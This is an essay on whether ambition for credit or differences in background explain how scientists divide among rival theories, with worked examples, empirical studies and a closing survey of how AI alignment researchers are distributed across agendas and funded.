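In a smaller made-up example, ten researchers choose between theory A and theory B, at most one of which is true. If n researchers work on a theory, its chance of success is 0.6n/(n + 2) for A and 0.4n/(n + 2) for B. The first researcher on A adds 0.2 to its chance, the second adds 0.1, and each later one adds less. The theories can't both succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of their chances.

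| Researchers on A and B | Field's chance | Credit for each on A | Credit for each on B | Credit after moving from A to B | Credit after moving from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | – | 0.133 | – |
| 8 and 2 | 0.680 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.707 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.717 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.067 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.714 | 0.086 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
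| 2 and 8 | 0.620 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.120 |

If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 0.05 chance of the credit. One who moves to B would be alone on that theory and have a 0.133 chance, so she moves. A second and a third researcher also gain by following her. The movement stops with seven on A and three on B, because a researcher on A then has a 0.067 chance and would have the same chance if she moved to B.

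If all ten start on B instead, they switch to A until the split is 6 to 4. A researcher who then left A would drop from 0.075 to 0.057, and one who left B would stay at 0.067. Nobody gains by switching when the split is 7 to 3 or 6 to 4.

The best split for the field is 6 researchers on A and 4 on B, but credit seekers who start on A stop at 7 and 3. If one more researcher moved to B, she would add 0.027 to B's chance and take only 0.017 from A's. She has no reason to move, though, because credit seekers respond to their share of a theory's chance rather than to how much they add to it. Her share of A's chance is 0.067, four times what she adds, because most of the credit she can expect on A would go to the other six if she left.

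### The same split from a different cause

Now suppose the ten researchers care nothing for credit and each works on the theory she believes. They trained in different places and collected different data, so they disagree, as scientists do on Solomon's account. If their backgrounds happen to divide them 5 to 5, the field's chance of success is 0.714, slightly better than credit seekers achieve when they stop at 7 to 3. A split of 8 to 2 gives 0.68. Even 2 to 8, with most people on the less promising theory, gives 0.62, well above the 0.50 they would get if they all worked on the more promising one.

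These researchers do well only if their backgrounds differ. If each one's background were a separate coin toss, the field's chance of success would average about 0.70. If one teacher had trained all ten and a single coin toss decided which theory that teacher preferred, the average would be about 0.42, worse than if everyone had chosen the favourite.

A historian who finds a field split 6 to 4 therefore can't tell from the numbers whether ambition or disagreement produced the split. A nearly perfect distribution is not evidence for or against the credit explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, the historian would have to find out which researchers chose each theory and why.

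### Where the pursuit of credit helps a field, and where it doesn't

Kitcher also applies the model to the dispute over phlogiston. There is no prize here, so he supposes that each chemist wants posterity to remember her as an early champion of the theory that wins. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two theories are true. As long as each theory has enough people to give it a full trial, the chemists settle in proportion to these probabilities, with

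n = q₁N/(q₁ + q₂)

of them on the first. On the morning when the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, 51 chemists in every 100 would have worked on it. After Lavoisier's noon experiment reversed the figures, two of them would have switched. In Kitcher's opening story, where each chemist simply follows the evidence, all 100 switch.

Kitcher also works out when dividing is worth it. A community that puts everyone on one theory gains an amount u₁ if the theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. A divided community gains a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its problems while the other, after a fair chance, does not. If a true theory that gets a full trial overcomes its problems with probability p, dividing is better when

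p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Suppose p is 0.8 and u₂ is half of u₁. Dividing is then better until the gap between the two probabilities reaches 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.6, so the community should concentrate on the leading theory. But credit seekers who were already divided would stay split 80 to 20, provided twenty people are enough for a full trial. The desire for credit can therefore keep people on a theory longer than is good for the field.

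The desire for credit can also fail to draw anyone to a second method. In the version of Kitcher's model where a method yields little until it has a critical mass of people, someone who switches alone may achieve almost nothing. Suppose again that 100 chemists choose between crystallography, with a ceiling of 0.5, and model building, with a ceiling of 0.4, and that a method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling. If everyone uses crystallography, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Someone who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.13%, so everyone stays. The community then has a 50% chance of success when it could have had 90%.

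Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move to models and take the laboratory's students along, which may make the group large enough for the move to be worthwhile. Five people are enough in this example, since each would have a chance of about 0.59%. Others would then gain by following one at a time, until the community settled at 56 to 44. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy inside laboratories can make a field more flexible. A director's authority counts as deference on Solomon's list. Deference usually gathers scientists on one theory, but here it helps to spread them out because there are many directors, each controlling only a small group.

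The philosopher Michael Strevens refined the credit explanation in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and anyone who was about to make it gets almost none. Strevens explains this apparently harsh rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes, suited to discoveries that society needs only once. Suppose two laboratories work independently on the same problem, with 80% and 40% chances of solving it, and a recruit would add ten percentage points to either. If late successes also earned credit, the recruit would have equal reason to join either laboratory. Under the priority rule, assuming each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the recruit would add 8 points to the stronger laboratory's chance of winning the credit but only 6 to the weaker one's. The rule therefore gives the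 recruit more reason to join the stronger laboratory, which would make the discovery 6 points more likely, than the weaker one, which would make it only 2 points more likely.

### One influence among dozens

Solomon criticised Kitcher's wider account in *Legend naturalism and scientific progress* (1995), an essay on *The Advancement of Science*. "Legend" is Kitcher's name for the traditional picture of science as a rational advance towards the truth. Kitcher set out to replace it with an account of how real communities reach agreement. Solomon argues that his discussions support a more conservative view than the one he announced, and she calls this more conservative view "Legend Naturalism". She then uses four historical examples, each harder for Kitcher than the last, to argue that neither view adequately accounts for scientific progress. She wants an account that draws more on psychology,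 and a standard for judging science that is more social and less concerned with truth.

She also objects to using credit in particular to explain how scientists distribute their effort, because credit is only one of dozens of influences and a model that includes only the desire for credit omits the rest.

Kitcher would agree that the model is incomplete, since he calls human ambition only the beginning of the story. A defender of credit could add that Solomon's tally gives credit a single point whatever its strength, even though credit could influence more scientists than everything else on the list combined.

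But Kitcher hasn't measured how strong credit's influence is either. His chemists are imaginary, so his calculations show only that ambition could divide a field well, not that it has done so in an actual field. The model also determines only how many people work on each theory, not which three of its ten interchangeable researchers leave for theory B. To explain who took which side over continental drift, a defender of the credit explanation has to add that geologists with southern fossils had more to gain from drift, which makes the explanation depend on the differences in background that Solomon was describing.

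### Whether ambition deserves special treatment

Solomon also sees no justification for treating economic motives as useful to science but ideology as useless. Economists have long studied self-interest and have convenient mathematics for it, but that doesn't make it better for geology than national pride or religious conviction.

Kitcher doesn't quite make this mistake in the 1990 paper. He includes devotion to political causes among the things that may bring a community closer to the best distribution, and thinks that even greed and fraud may be useful. But he gives formulas only for ambition, so a reader could easily conclude that ambition is the motive that matters.

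Ambition also does harm that the lottery leaves out, since a scientist can get credit for a false result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher and the philosopher Alvin Goldman treated this as a problem of setting penalties large enough that a scientist who cares only about credit will still report honestly. The encyclopedia objects that this depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a faked result brings credit worth 10 if nobody notices and a loss of 50 if somebody does. The expected gain from faking then outweighs the expected loss unless the chance of detection is above one in six. Detection can also come late. Andrew Wakefield claimed in 1998 to have found a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and others took 12 years to debunk the claim.

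So ambition doesn't deserve trust in its own right. The better reason for giving it special treatment, which Kitcher took from Fisher, is that credit attracts researchers to a theory less strongly as more of them work on it. In the example, a researcher on theory A can expect 0.2 if she is the only one and 0.05 if she is one of ten. Ideology doesn't weaken in this way, since a biologist who likes the idea that the nucleus controls the cell will like it just as much after a thousand others have adopted it.

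This gives credit an advantage that doesn't show up in a tally of influences, but any influence that weakens as more people join a theory has the same advantage. One example is the motive of the French biologists who avoided Mendelian genetics because the Americans were so far ahead. Solomon lists it among the non-empirical influences, but it is very nearly Kitcher's mechanism. The two explanations therefore overlap, and anyone who lists influences should note which of them would weaken in this way.

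### Whether the idealisations matter

Solomon also objects that idealised models do not describe how scientists actually decide. The chemists in Kitcher's model know how many people use each method, how likely each method is to work, and how much one more person would help, but real scientists do not know any of this exactly.

Kitcher replies that philosophers idealise in the same way when they study evidence. They assign exact probabilities to theories, although working scientists have only a rough sense of which theory is ahead. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because someone who studies how scientists ought to weigh evidence can reasonably imagine a perfect reasoner. Kitcher's claim is partly about what actual ambition would lead people to do, which depends on whether they have the information.

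A better defence is that a simplified model can isolate one mechanism, as a physicist might ignore air resistance to study gravity. That is legitimate if the result still holds when some of the missing detail is put back. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg ask whether Kitcher's and Strevens's results still hold, and argue that they depend heavily on how much scientists know about the projects and one another. Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative in which research approaches are points on a landscape. The scientists don't know at first how good any approach is, and learn by exploring.

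The example with ten researchers shows how much their knowledge can matter. Suppose all ten think theory B's ceiling is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. Someone who moved to B alone would then expect a chance of 0.033, which is less than the 0.05 she has on A. All ten therefore stay on A, and the field's chance of success is 0.50. They want credit as much as before, but this doesn't lead any of them to try B because they all underestimate its chances.

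If one researcher with an unusual background believes in B and works on it alone, the field's chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If her results then persuade the others that B's ceiling is 0.4, two more will join her for the credit and the field will split 7 to 3. Du Toit may have done something like this for continental drift by continuing to work on it while the physics seemed to rule it out. Disagreement can lead someone to start work on an unpopular theory, and credit can attract more people once the theory has produced results. Muldoon's 2013 review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* reaches a compatible conclusion from several models, that many of the benefits of dividing research come from differences among the researchers.

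### How well crowding corrects a bad split

Even when researchers judge the theories correctly, credit corrects a severe imbalance much more strongly than a mild one. When all ten researchers work on A, the first to leave raises her chance of credit from 0.05 to 0.133. When two have left and eight remain, the next to leave raises hers only from 0.06 to 0.08.

This matters because a researcher who changes theories may have to learn new techniques, give up equipment and start again without a reputation. If moving to B halved the credit each researcher could expect there, the first would still move, since half of 0.133 is more than 0.05. The second would stay, because she could expect 0.055 on A and only 0.05 on B. Credit would therefore end unanimity but leave the field at 9 to 1, far from the best split, with a chance of success of 0.62.

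The correction also works only if scientists move one after another and notice when others have moved. If all ten on A moved to B in the same month, B would be as crowded as A had been, and the field's chance would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Each would then have a reason to go back. Real scientists seldom all move at once, but training takes years, and students who enter an uncrowded specialty in the same year may find it crowded when they finish.

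The timing of the reward is a greater difficulty. In Kitcher's lottery, the credit arrives when a theory succeeds, so a scientist can ignore what her colleagues think of it in the meantime. But Rous waited 55 years for his Nobel Prize, longer than most careers. Most scientists need a grant and a job long before they could receive such credit, and the people who award these usually accept the established theory. Bittner faced this conflict with his "milk factor". So few people were studying cancer viruses that he could win a great deal of credit if they proved real, but he might have lost his grant if he had called the factor a virus.

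Crowding can therefore lower each scientist's chance of a famous discovery but make it easier to get the support she needs to make one, because a crowded theory has more senior people to referee papers, sit on grant panels and hire students. Which effect is stronger depends on how a field awards its jobs and money. Viola similarly argues that a good distribution of scientists depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on anything like an invisible hand. If a funding agency pays for several approaches and judges each by its results, a researcher can join an uncrowded one and still find support. If the same few reviewers must approve every project, the pursuit of credit may keep her working on the same theory as most of her colleagues.

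## How to tell whether biases or credit explain the spread

The credit and disagreement explanations for a divided field differ on whether researchers believe the theory they work on, whether their backgrounds predict which theory they choose, whether they avoid a theory that already has many supporters, and whether they switch theories when prizes or funding change. An investigator can check each point separately, but counting how many researchers work on each theory can't show which explanation is right. The best evidence on each point comes from a different science, so it is more useful for learning how to run the tests than for settling any one dispute.

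### Do researchers believe in the theory they work on?

Credit can lead people to work on a theory they think is probably wrong, while Solomon expects most people to believe in the theory they work on. An investigator can therefore ask each researcher which theory she works on and which is most likely to be right, then look at the answers from the smaller camp. Suppose 60 researchers work on theory A and 40 on theory B. If 35 of the 40 say that A is probably right, belief can't explain why they work on B. If 35 of the 40 say that B is probably right, the difference in belief is enough to explain the split, though credit may still have contributed.

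A large survey of psychologists comes close to this design. For *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) sent invitations to 278,692 email addresses of people who had published in psychology journals and received 7,973 complete responses. Respondents gave their positions on 16 disputed questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and some chose each extreme on every question. Most agreed that rational self-interest is a poor model of human behaviour, but they split into two camps over whether personality is stable through life, and over whether things like short-term memory really exist or are only theoretical constructs.

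The respondents' beliefs correlated with their research methods. Those who used mathematical models rated such models about 0.7 standard deviations more important to psychology than other respondents did. Those who used brain imaging put more weight on biological mechanisms, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and less on people's social environment, by about 0.5. The result about social environment is the most interesting for this test, because someone who took up brain imaging only for their career would have no need to think that social environment matters less.

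These answers fit Solomon's account better than Kitcher's, but people also come to believe in the work they do every day. A student might choose brain imaging for the job prospects and sincerely believe in biological explanations ten years later. The test works properly only if the investigator knows what people thought before they chose, so the investigator would have to ask students as they enter a field and again some years later. The 16 questions are also broader than a choice between two theories, and a psychologist can study memory whichever side she takes on most of them.

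A researcher who works on a theory without believing it isn't necessarily seeking credit, either. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how philosophers and sociologists have explained that episode, the geophysicist J. T. Wilson worked on three rival hypotheses at once in the late 1950s and early 1960s: that the earth was contracting, that it was expanding, and that currents in the rock below moved its surface. Wilson can't have believed all three, and the most likely reason he studied them together is that he had not made up his mind. To count a case as evidence for credit, an investigator needs some sign that the researcher chose a theory because few others were working on it.

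### Does background predict who chooses which theory?

Solomon expects training, fieldwork and temperament to predict who chooses which theory, whereas Kitcher's model treats researchers as interchangeable.

In 1986, the sociologist John Stewart tested this by comparing geologists' careers with the attitudes to continental drift they expressed up to the 1950s. Geologists familiar with material from the Southern Hemisphere tended to support drift, as Solomon's account predicts. So did scientists who had trained outside the earth sciences. The more a geologist had published before taking a position, the more negative that position tended to be.

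Stewart suggested that southern experience either forced geologists to consider some of the most persuasive evidence for drift or limited the ways they could interpret it, and neither reading involves a reward. Geologists with southern data may also have had more credit to gain from drift, but that doesn't explain why people trained outside the earth sciences favoured it, since they had no special stock of southern fossils to gain credit from. They may have had less to lose, which would support the credit explanation, or they may never have absorbed the habits that made drift look absurd, which would support Solomon's explanation from biases.

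The psychologists' survey is again the best source on temperament. Of the traits Sulik and colleagues measured, tolerance of ambiguity correlated with positions on the widest range of questions. People who tolerated more ambiguity were less likely to accept the model of rational self-interest (a correlation of −0.18), less likely to think that constructs such as working memory really exist (−0.15), and more likely to favour explanations that combine several processes (0.12). Across all the traits, the correlations that passed the team's significance test ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 in size.

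Those numbers are small, since a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. Sulik and colleagues reply that a much stronger effect would have been obvious to everyone long ago. They also found that respondents with similar traits tended to hold similar positions even after allowing for shared research areas, methods and topics. Positions were linked to traits nearly as strongly as to research area, and about half as strongly as to methods.

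Temperament had much less to do with what people published. The team matched survey answers to publication records for respondents who agreed to it. Psychologists with similar traits cited slightly more similar literature, but the effect was about a hundredth as large as that of working in the same area. This matters because a field's distribution of effort depends on what people work on rather than the opinions they give in a survey. Temperament could still have influenced which area they chose, but the analysis would miss this because it controls for area.

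Small effects are consistent with a theory in which dozens of influences each have a small effect. If ten independent influences each accounted for 3% of the variation, together they would account for 30%. But influences on scientists are seldom independent, and anything, including credit, could explain the rest of the variation. The survey also received answers from only about 3% of the addresses, and people described their own traits, which they may not know well. When people retake the ambiguity test after six months, their two scores correlate at only 0.63. Noise like this usually weakens the measured correlations, so the true ones may be somewhat larger.

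Scientists' backgrounds don't always predict their positions. Sulik and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to explain psychologists' disagreements about research methods by their politics mostly found no connection. But they also cite work linking cognitive scientists' views on whether mental pictures play a real part in thinking to how vivid their own mental pictures are. This is a very pure case of salience, since each scientist has data on the question that nobody else can see.

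### Do researchers avoid a crowded theory?

This test bears most directly on Kitcher's mechanism, since most biases would not make scientists react to a crowd, and peer pressure would draw them to it. A theory usually has many supporters because it looks promising, so comparing popular theories with unpopular ones won't help. The investigator needs an event that adds people to a theory for a reason unrelated to how promising it looks.

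The collapse of the Soviet Union was such an event for mathematics. According to *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, nearly 10% of Soviet mathematicians left the country, and a disproportionate number settled in America. Some fields received many émigrés and others few. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many. The drawbacks of crowding outweighed the attraction of learning from gifted new colleagues.

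The crowding hurt Americans whose work overlapped with the émigrés'. In a companion study, Borjas and Doran found that these Americans became less productive and had fewer major successes. They were also more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing.

This is strong evidence that scientists respond to crowding, because the Americans' training and temperament did not change when the émigrés arrived. It is weaker evidence about how scientists choose between rival theories. A mathematician can switch branches without changing her mind, since a theorem in one branch doesn't count against a theorem in another. A geologist who left the majority in 1930 to work on drift had to take up a theory that most colleagues thought was physically impossible. Crowding may move scientists easily only when they can move without changing their beliefs.

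Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, gives a more detailed picture of competition. Biologists deposit structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and quality scores for each structure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how promising each structure was from facts that a biologist would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. Structures at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th percentile. Biologists also finished the more promising structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

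More people worked on the more promising structures, as credit seekers would, but so would biologists who only wanted to study the most important proteins. To isolate the effect of competition, Hill and Stein compared other researchers with structural genomics groups, whose incentives differ. These groups receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply in these groups than elsewhere as the promise of a structure rose. This supports the view that the wish to be first causes much of the hurry. It is weaker evidence about how researchers distribute their effort, because the comparison measures how well they did their projects, not which projects they chose.

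Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with good early results. Those told that it would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival team at 72%, compared with 57% among those told that it would appear in a medium-impact journal. In another question, biologists told that a rival was very likely said they expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17. A wider version drew 8,237 responses, and in every field researchers expected to finish sooner if they had a rival. Scientists therefore notice crowding, as Kitcher's model requires. But the questions allowed them to react only by changing how quickly and carefully they worked. It would be easy and useful to also ask whether they would switch to another project.

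How much crowding should deter researchers depends on what they get if they lose the race. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish. According to an account from iSchools, an association of university schools of information, their papers were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. Losing a race therefore reduces the reward, but the runner-up still gets a good deal of it.

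In Kitcher's lottery, the losers get no credit, and giving them a modest share is enough to stop credit from spreading researchers across theories. In the earlier example with all ten researchers on theory A, the first to leave raises her expected credit from 0.05 to 0.133. But if everyone else on a successful theory gets a fifth of the winner's credit, staying on A is worth 0.14 and nobody leaves. The biologists who were beaten seem to keep much more than a fifth. They had almost finished their structures, though, and most people who work on a winning theory are not that close to the winning result.

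Scientists' beliefs about these losses may matter more than the losses themselves. Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists, who, according to iSchools, greatly overestimated the chance of losing a race and the penalty for losing. On average, they put the chance at 27%. Fear of competition may therefore push scientists away from crowded problems more strongly than the actual rewards would.

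### Does effort follow the rewards?

If a funder or a prize committee raises the reward for working on a theory, scientists who seek credit should move to it, while those who work on a rival theory because they believe in it have less reason to switch.

The US National Institutes of Health regularly invites applications on topics it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to measure how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, and found that even a small change takes a lot. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The elasticity of science* (2018), the agency would have to offer four times the funds, or about an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a small difference.

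A topic's closeness to scientists' earlier work affected whether they applied far more than money did. In the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists whose past work was in the top 1% for similarity to the topic were much more likely to apply, and the effect was about 100 times larger than at the 80th percentile.

The difficulty of switching topics would hold back even a scientist who cares only about credit, so Myers's result counts against a model in which scientists switch freely but doesn't show whether they want credit. A large response would not have proved that they want credit either, because a researcher who has always believed in a neglected theory would also apply for money to work on it. A new prize is therefore a cleaner test than a new grant, since a prize mostly supplies recognition, while a grant also supplies the means to do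 the work.

The fairest test uses people with little to give up, such as doctoral students choosing a first topic. If many students with no earlier leaning towards a theory choose it after the rewards rise, credit is the better explanation. If only students who already favoured the theory choose it, the rewards have just removed an obstacle for them.

Job security also affects the response. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of academic researchers a hypothetical grant and randomly varied its size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Both larger and longer grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Myers and Tham conclude that much of the racing in science is for resources.

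The difference between tenured and untenured professors is easier to explain by rewards than by most of the biases on Solomon's list. A professor with tenure won't lose her job over a failed project, but she is no less fond of her own data than before. The difference also supports the worry that junior researchers stay with established theories because they need an early success. However, the grants were hypothetical, and people may take more risks in a survey than in their own careers.

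### Why one result can fit both explanations

The deaths of eminent scientists show how hard the two causes are to separate. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the subfields of 452 academic life scientists who died early. Afterwards the scientists' collaborators published far less in those subfields, while everyone else published about 8% more. The increase could have come because the death of a dominant competitor left more credit for others to win, or, as Solomon's account would have it, because people had been deferring to an authority who was now gone. Each death removed both a competitor and an authority, so we can't tell from the 8% increase which mattered.

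The newcomers' choice of work is more informative. People who came for the credit left open by the scientist's death might be expected to take up that scientist's unfinished problems, while people who had been holding back would bring their own ideas. In the version of the study published in 2019, the newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research, which favours the explanation that deference to authority had kept them out. But an eminent scientist may also referee the papers and advise on the grants in a subfield. Outsiders who stayed away for that reason were acting on the expectation, perhaps correct, that they would get no credit, rather than deferring to anyone's judgment.

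Training raises the same problem. A student may join a famous laboratory because its members get good jobs, then spend five years collecting its kind of data and learning its objections to rival theories. By the end she believes in its approach, and her background predicts her choice. She would count as evidence for Solomon's account on the tests of both belief and background, even though she joined the laboratory to get a good job. Asking her which other laboratories she considered, and why she turned them down, would identify some of these cases.

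Stewart's finding about publications also has several possible explanations. He called it "investment in orthodoxy", meaning that geologists with many papers had more to lose if the established view fell. The philosopher Ronald Giere similarly thought that few geologists in the 1920s had an interest in accepting drift, because it would have made much of their professional knowledge useless. But geologists with many papers might also have been prouder, or have known more of the evidence against drift. It would help to compare geologists who had published on the history of the continents with others who had published as much on unrelated subjects. If both groups resisted drift equally, general caution from age or seniority would be a better explanation than investment.

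People are also unreliable about their own motives, and few will tell an interviewer that they chose a theory to become famous. Randomised surveys, such as those by Hill and Stein and by Myers and Tham, partly avoid this problem. They give respondents different versions of a question, so the investigator can see what influences their answers without anyone having to admit it. But the situations are imaginary, so it is best to check the answers against what people have actually done.

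Biases and credit can also operate at once. Imagine 100 researchers whose training inclines them to theory B and 100 whose training does not. With ordinary grants, 30 of the first group and 5 of the second choose B. When the grants double, the numbers rise to 60 and 10. An economist who studied only the grants would report that doubling them doubled support for B, and a historian who studied only training would report that it made people six times as likely to choose B. Both would be right, and 30 of the 35 new supporters would come from the group already inclined to B. Solomon accepts that different causes can have the same effect, so showing that credit worked in one dispute doesn't show that biases had no effect in it, or that credit will work in the next.

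### A checklist

An investigator should first decide which results would support which explanation, then collect evidence on all four points, preferably from people who have recently entered the field.

| What to check | Counts for credit | Counts for biases | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of people on the less popular theory | Most think the popular theory is more likely to be right, and chose the other because it was less crowded | Most already thought their theory was the better one before they joined | They believe in it now, but nobody knows what they thought at the start |
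| Background | People with equal prospects choose alike, whatever their training or temperament | Training, data or temperament predicts the choice among people with equal prospects | Students adopt the theory of a famous and well-connected teacher |
| Crowding | Newcomers avoid a theory after an unrelated event fills it with people | Newcomers ignore the influx or follow it | A promising theory has many people on it |
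| Rewards | A new prize attracts people with no earlier leaning towards the theory | Only people who already favoured the theory respond | Few established researchers move, because moving would cost them too much |

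## What is known about how alignment researchers choose agendas

Field reviews and funders' reports give a rough idea of how many people work on each alignment agenda and who pays them. There is much less evidence about why those people chose their agendas. Most of it comes from small surveys, remarks by people in the field, and one training programme that tried to produce researchers with unusual ideas. The findings fit several of Solomon's decision vectors, but nearly all of the findings also fit the pursuit of credit. Alignment researchers may also want to prevent a disaster, a motive that neither Solomon nor Kitcher treats as central.

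### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the most detailed estimates of how many full-time researchers work on each agenda. It covers a year of papers and forum posts and gives figures for several dozen agendas as of the end of 2025. The table adds up the review's ranges for related agendas and rounds the results.

| Group of agendas | What the researchers do | Full-time researchers |
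|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train existing models to behave better and correct faults as they appear | more than 500 |
| Interpretability | Study the computations inside a model | 380–930 |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities, deception and other faults | at least 340 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model in use | at least 100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
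| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that a system's outputs meet a formal safety specification | 10–100 |
| AI supervision of AI | Have models supervise, train or explain other models | 20–80 |
| Theory | Build mathematical accounts of agents, concepts and safe behaviour | 15–75 |
| Multi-agent work | Align groups of AI systems, or systems that serve many people | 40–65 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |

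The sums count some people more than once, since someone who studies deception may appear under both interpretability and evaluations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time researchers, up from about 300 in 2022, but the lowest figures for interpretability and evaluations alone add up to more than 700. The two counts probably also define the field differently, especially with regard to staff who train models at AI companies.

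Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and used only public information. They say they mostly captured work that people can already write papers about. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work listed invented paper titles. The entry now lists real ones, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

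The lowest total for interpretability is about five times the highest for theory, a difference probably too large for such errors to explain. Arb gives no number for agent foundations, the study of what a rational agent is in general, but names only eight people who work on it.

### Who pays for the work

Much of the money outside the AI companies comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Arb's head counts predate most of that increase, so some agendas may have grown considerably since.

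Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grant-makers with their totals. On a somewhat wider definition, Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the listed total. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026 because the OpenAI Foundation and several others plan large increases. These percentages are rough because some money appears in two rows and the list leaves out what governments and AI companies spend directly.

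A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that decisions are more independent. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also funding about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and has contributed to the first round of a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Different evaluators choose the grants in each case, which helps, but there are few of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve in its main round, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications, so its staff's views about which problems matter can affect what researchers propose.

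Totals by funder don't show how much each agenda receives. *A genealogy of AI safety* includes a hand-compiled table of grants by agenda. By that count, evaluations had received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, and interpretability only about $1 million. The interpretability figure understates total support because AI companies pay many interpretability researchers themselves, and the table separately counts the $50 million that the start-up Goodfire raised from investors. Control research depends more visibly on grants. Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with it, received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, and Manifund reports a newer Coefficient grant of more than $70 million over two years.

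### What surveys of researchers can tell us

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which covered their demographics, personality and opinions on disputed topics in alignment. AE Studio also published a tool for analysing the answers, so outsiders can check whether temperament is linked to scientific opinions, as Sulik and colleagues found among psychologists. A sample of 125 could reveal a strong link but would easily miss one as weak as those in psychology. AE Studio's own agenda is to look for neglected approaches, so it has some stake in whether researchers think the field is overlooking good ideas.

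For the *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers rated areas of AI reliability and security out of 5 for importance and for tractability. Each area's score for promise was the product of the two ratings. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Oversight of AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25 based on nine people's ratings, while tests of hacking ability scored 19.1 based on only four, so the order could change if one person changed their mind.

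The experts generally ranked practical testing above theory, which matches where most people work. But a researcher may rate evaluations highly because she already does them. To learn anything about how researchers choose agendas, an investigator would have to compare each expert's ratings with the agenda she works on, and preferably with what she thought before she started.

A smaller survey, CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?*, used a better method for avoiding peer pressure: 14 researchers answered 14 polls in private and could explain their reasons. Most of them work on reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, so their answers can't be taken to represent the field's. CaML acknowledges this and asks for better tracking of where alignment researchers agree and disagree.

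People argued about deference in the discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, whose respondents were attending an event on risks to human survival. One commenter complained that widely read memos by prominent people, on the organisers' reading list, promoted work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. An organiser agreed that the most popular memos stressed this danger and that some respondents had read them before answering, but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers as strongly as the commenter suggested.

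Nobody can settle that disagreement from the answers alone. Attendees may have agreed with the memos because prominent people wrote them, because the arguments were good, or because they already held the same view. If the organisers had randomly chosen some attendees to answer before seeing the reading list, a difference between the two groups would have shown how much the memos affected the answers. Giving a third group the same memos without their authors' names would have helped separate deference from persuasion.

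### Mentors, employers and forums

Many people enter the field through training programmes. The best known is MATS, formerly SERI MATS, which matches newcomers with established alignment researchers. Commenters on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* describe it as an apprenticeship in which each newcomer works with one mentor. They say MATS favoured applicants who already had connections or work in the field. A participant in the first run, in 2021 and 2022, remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later ones.

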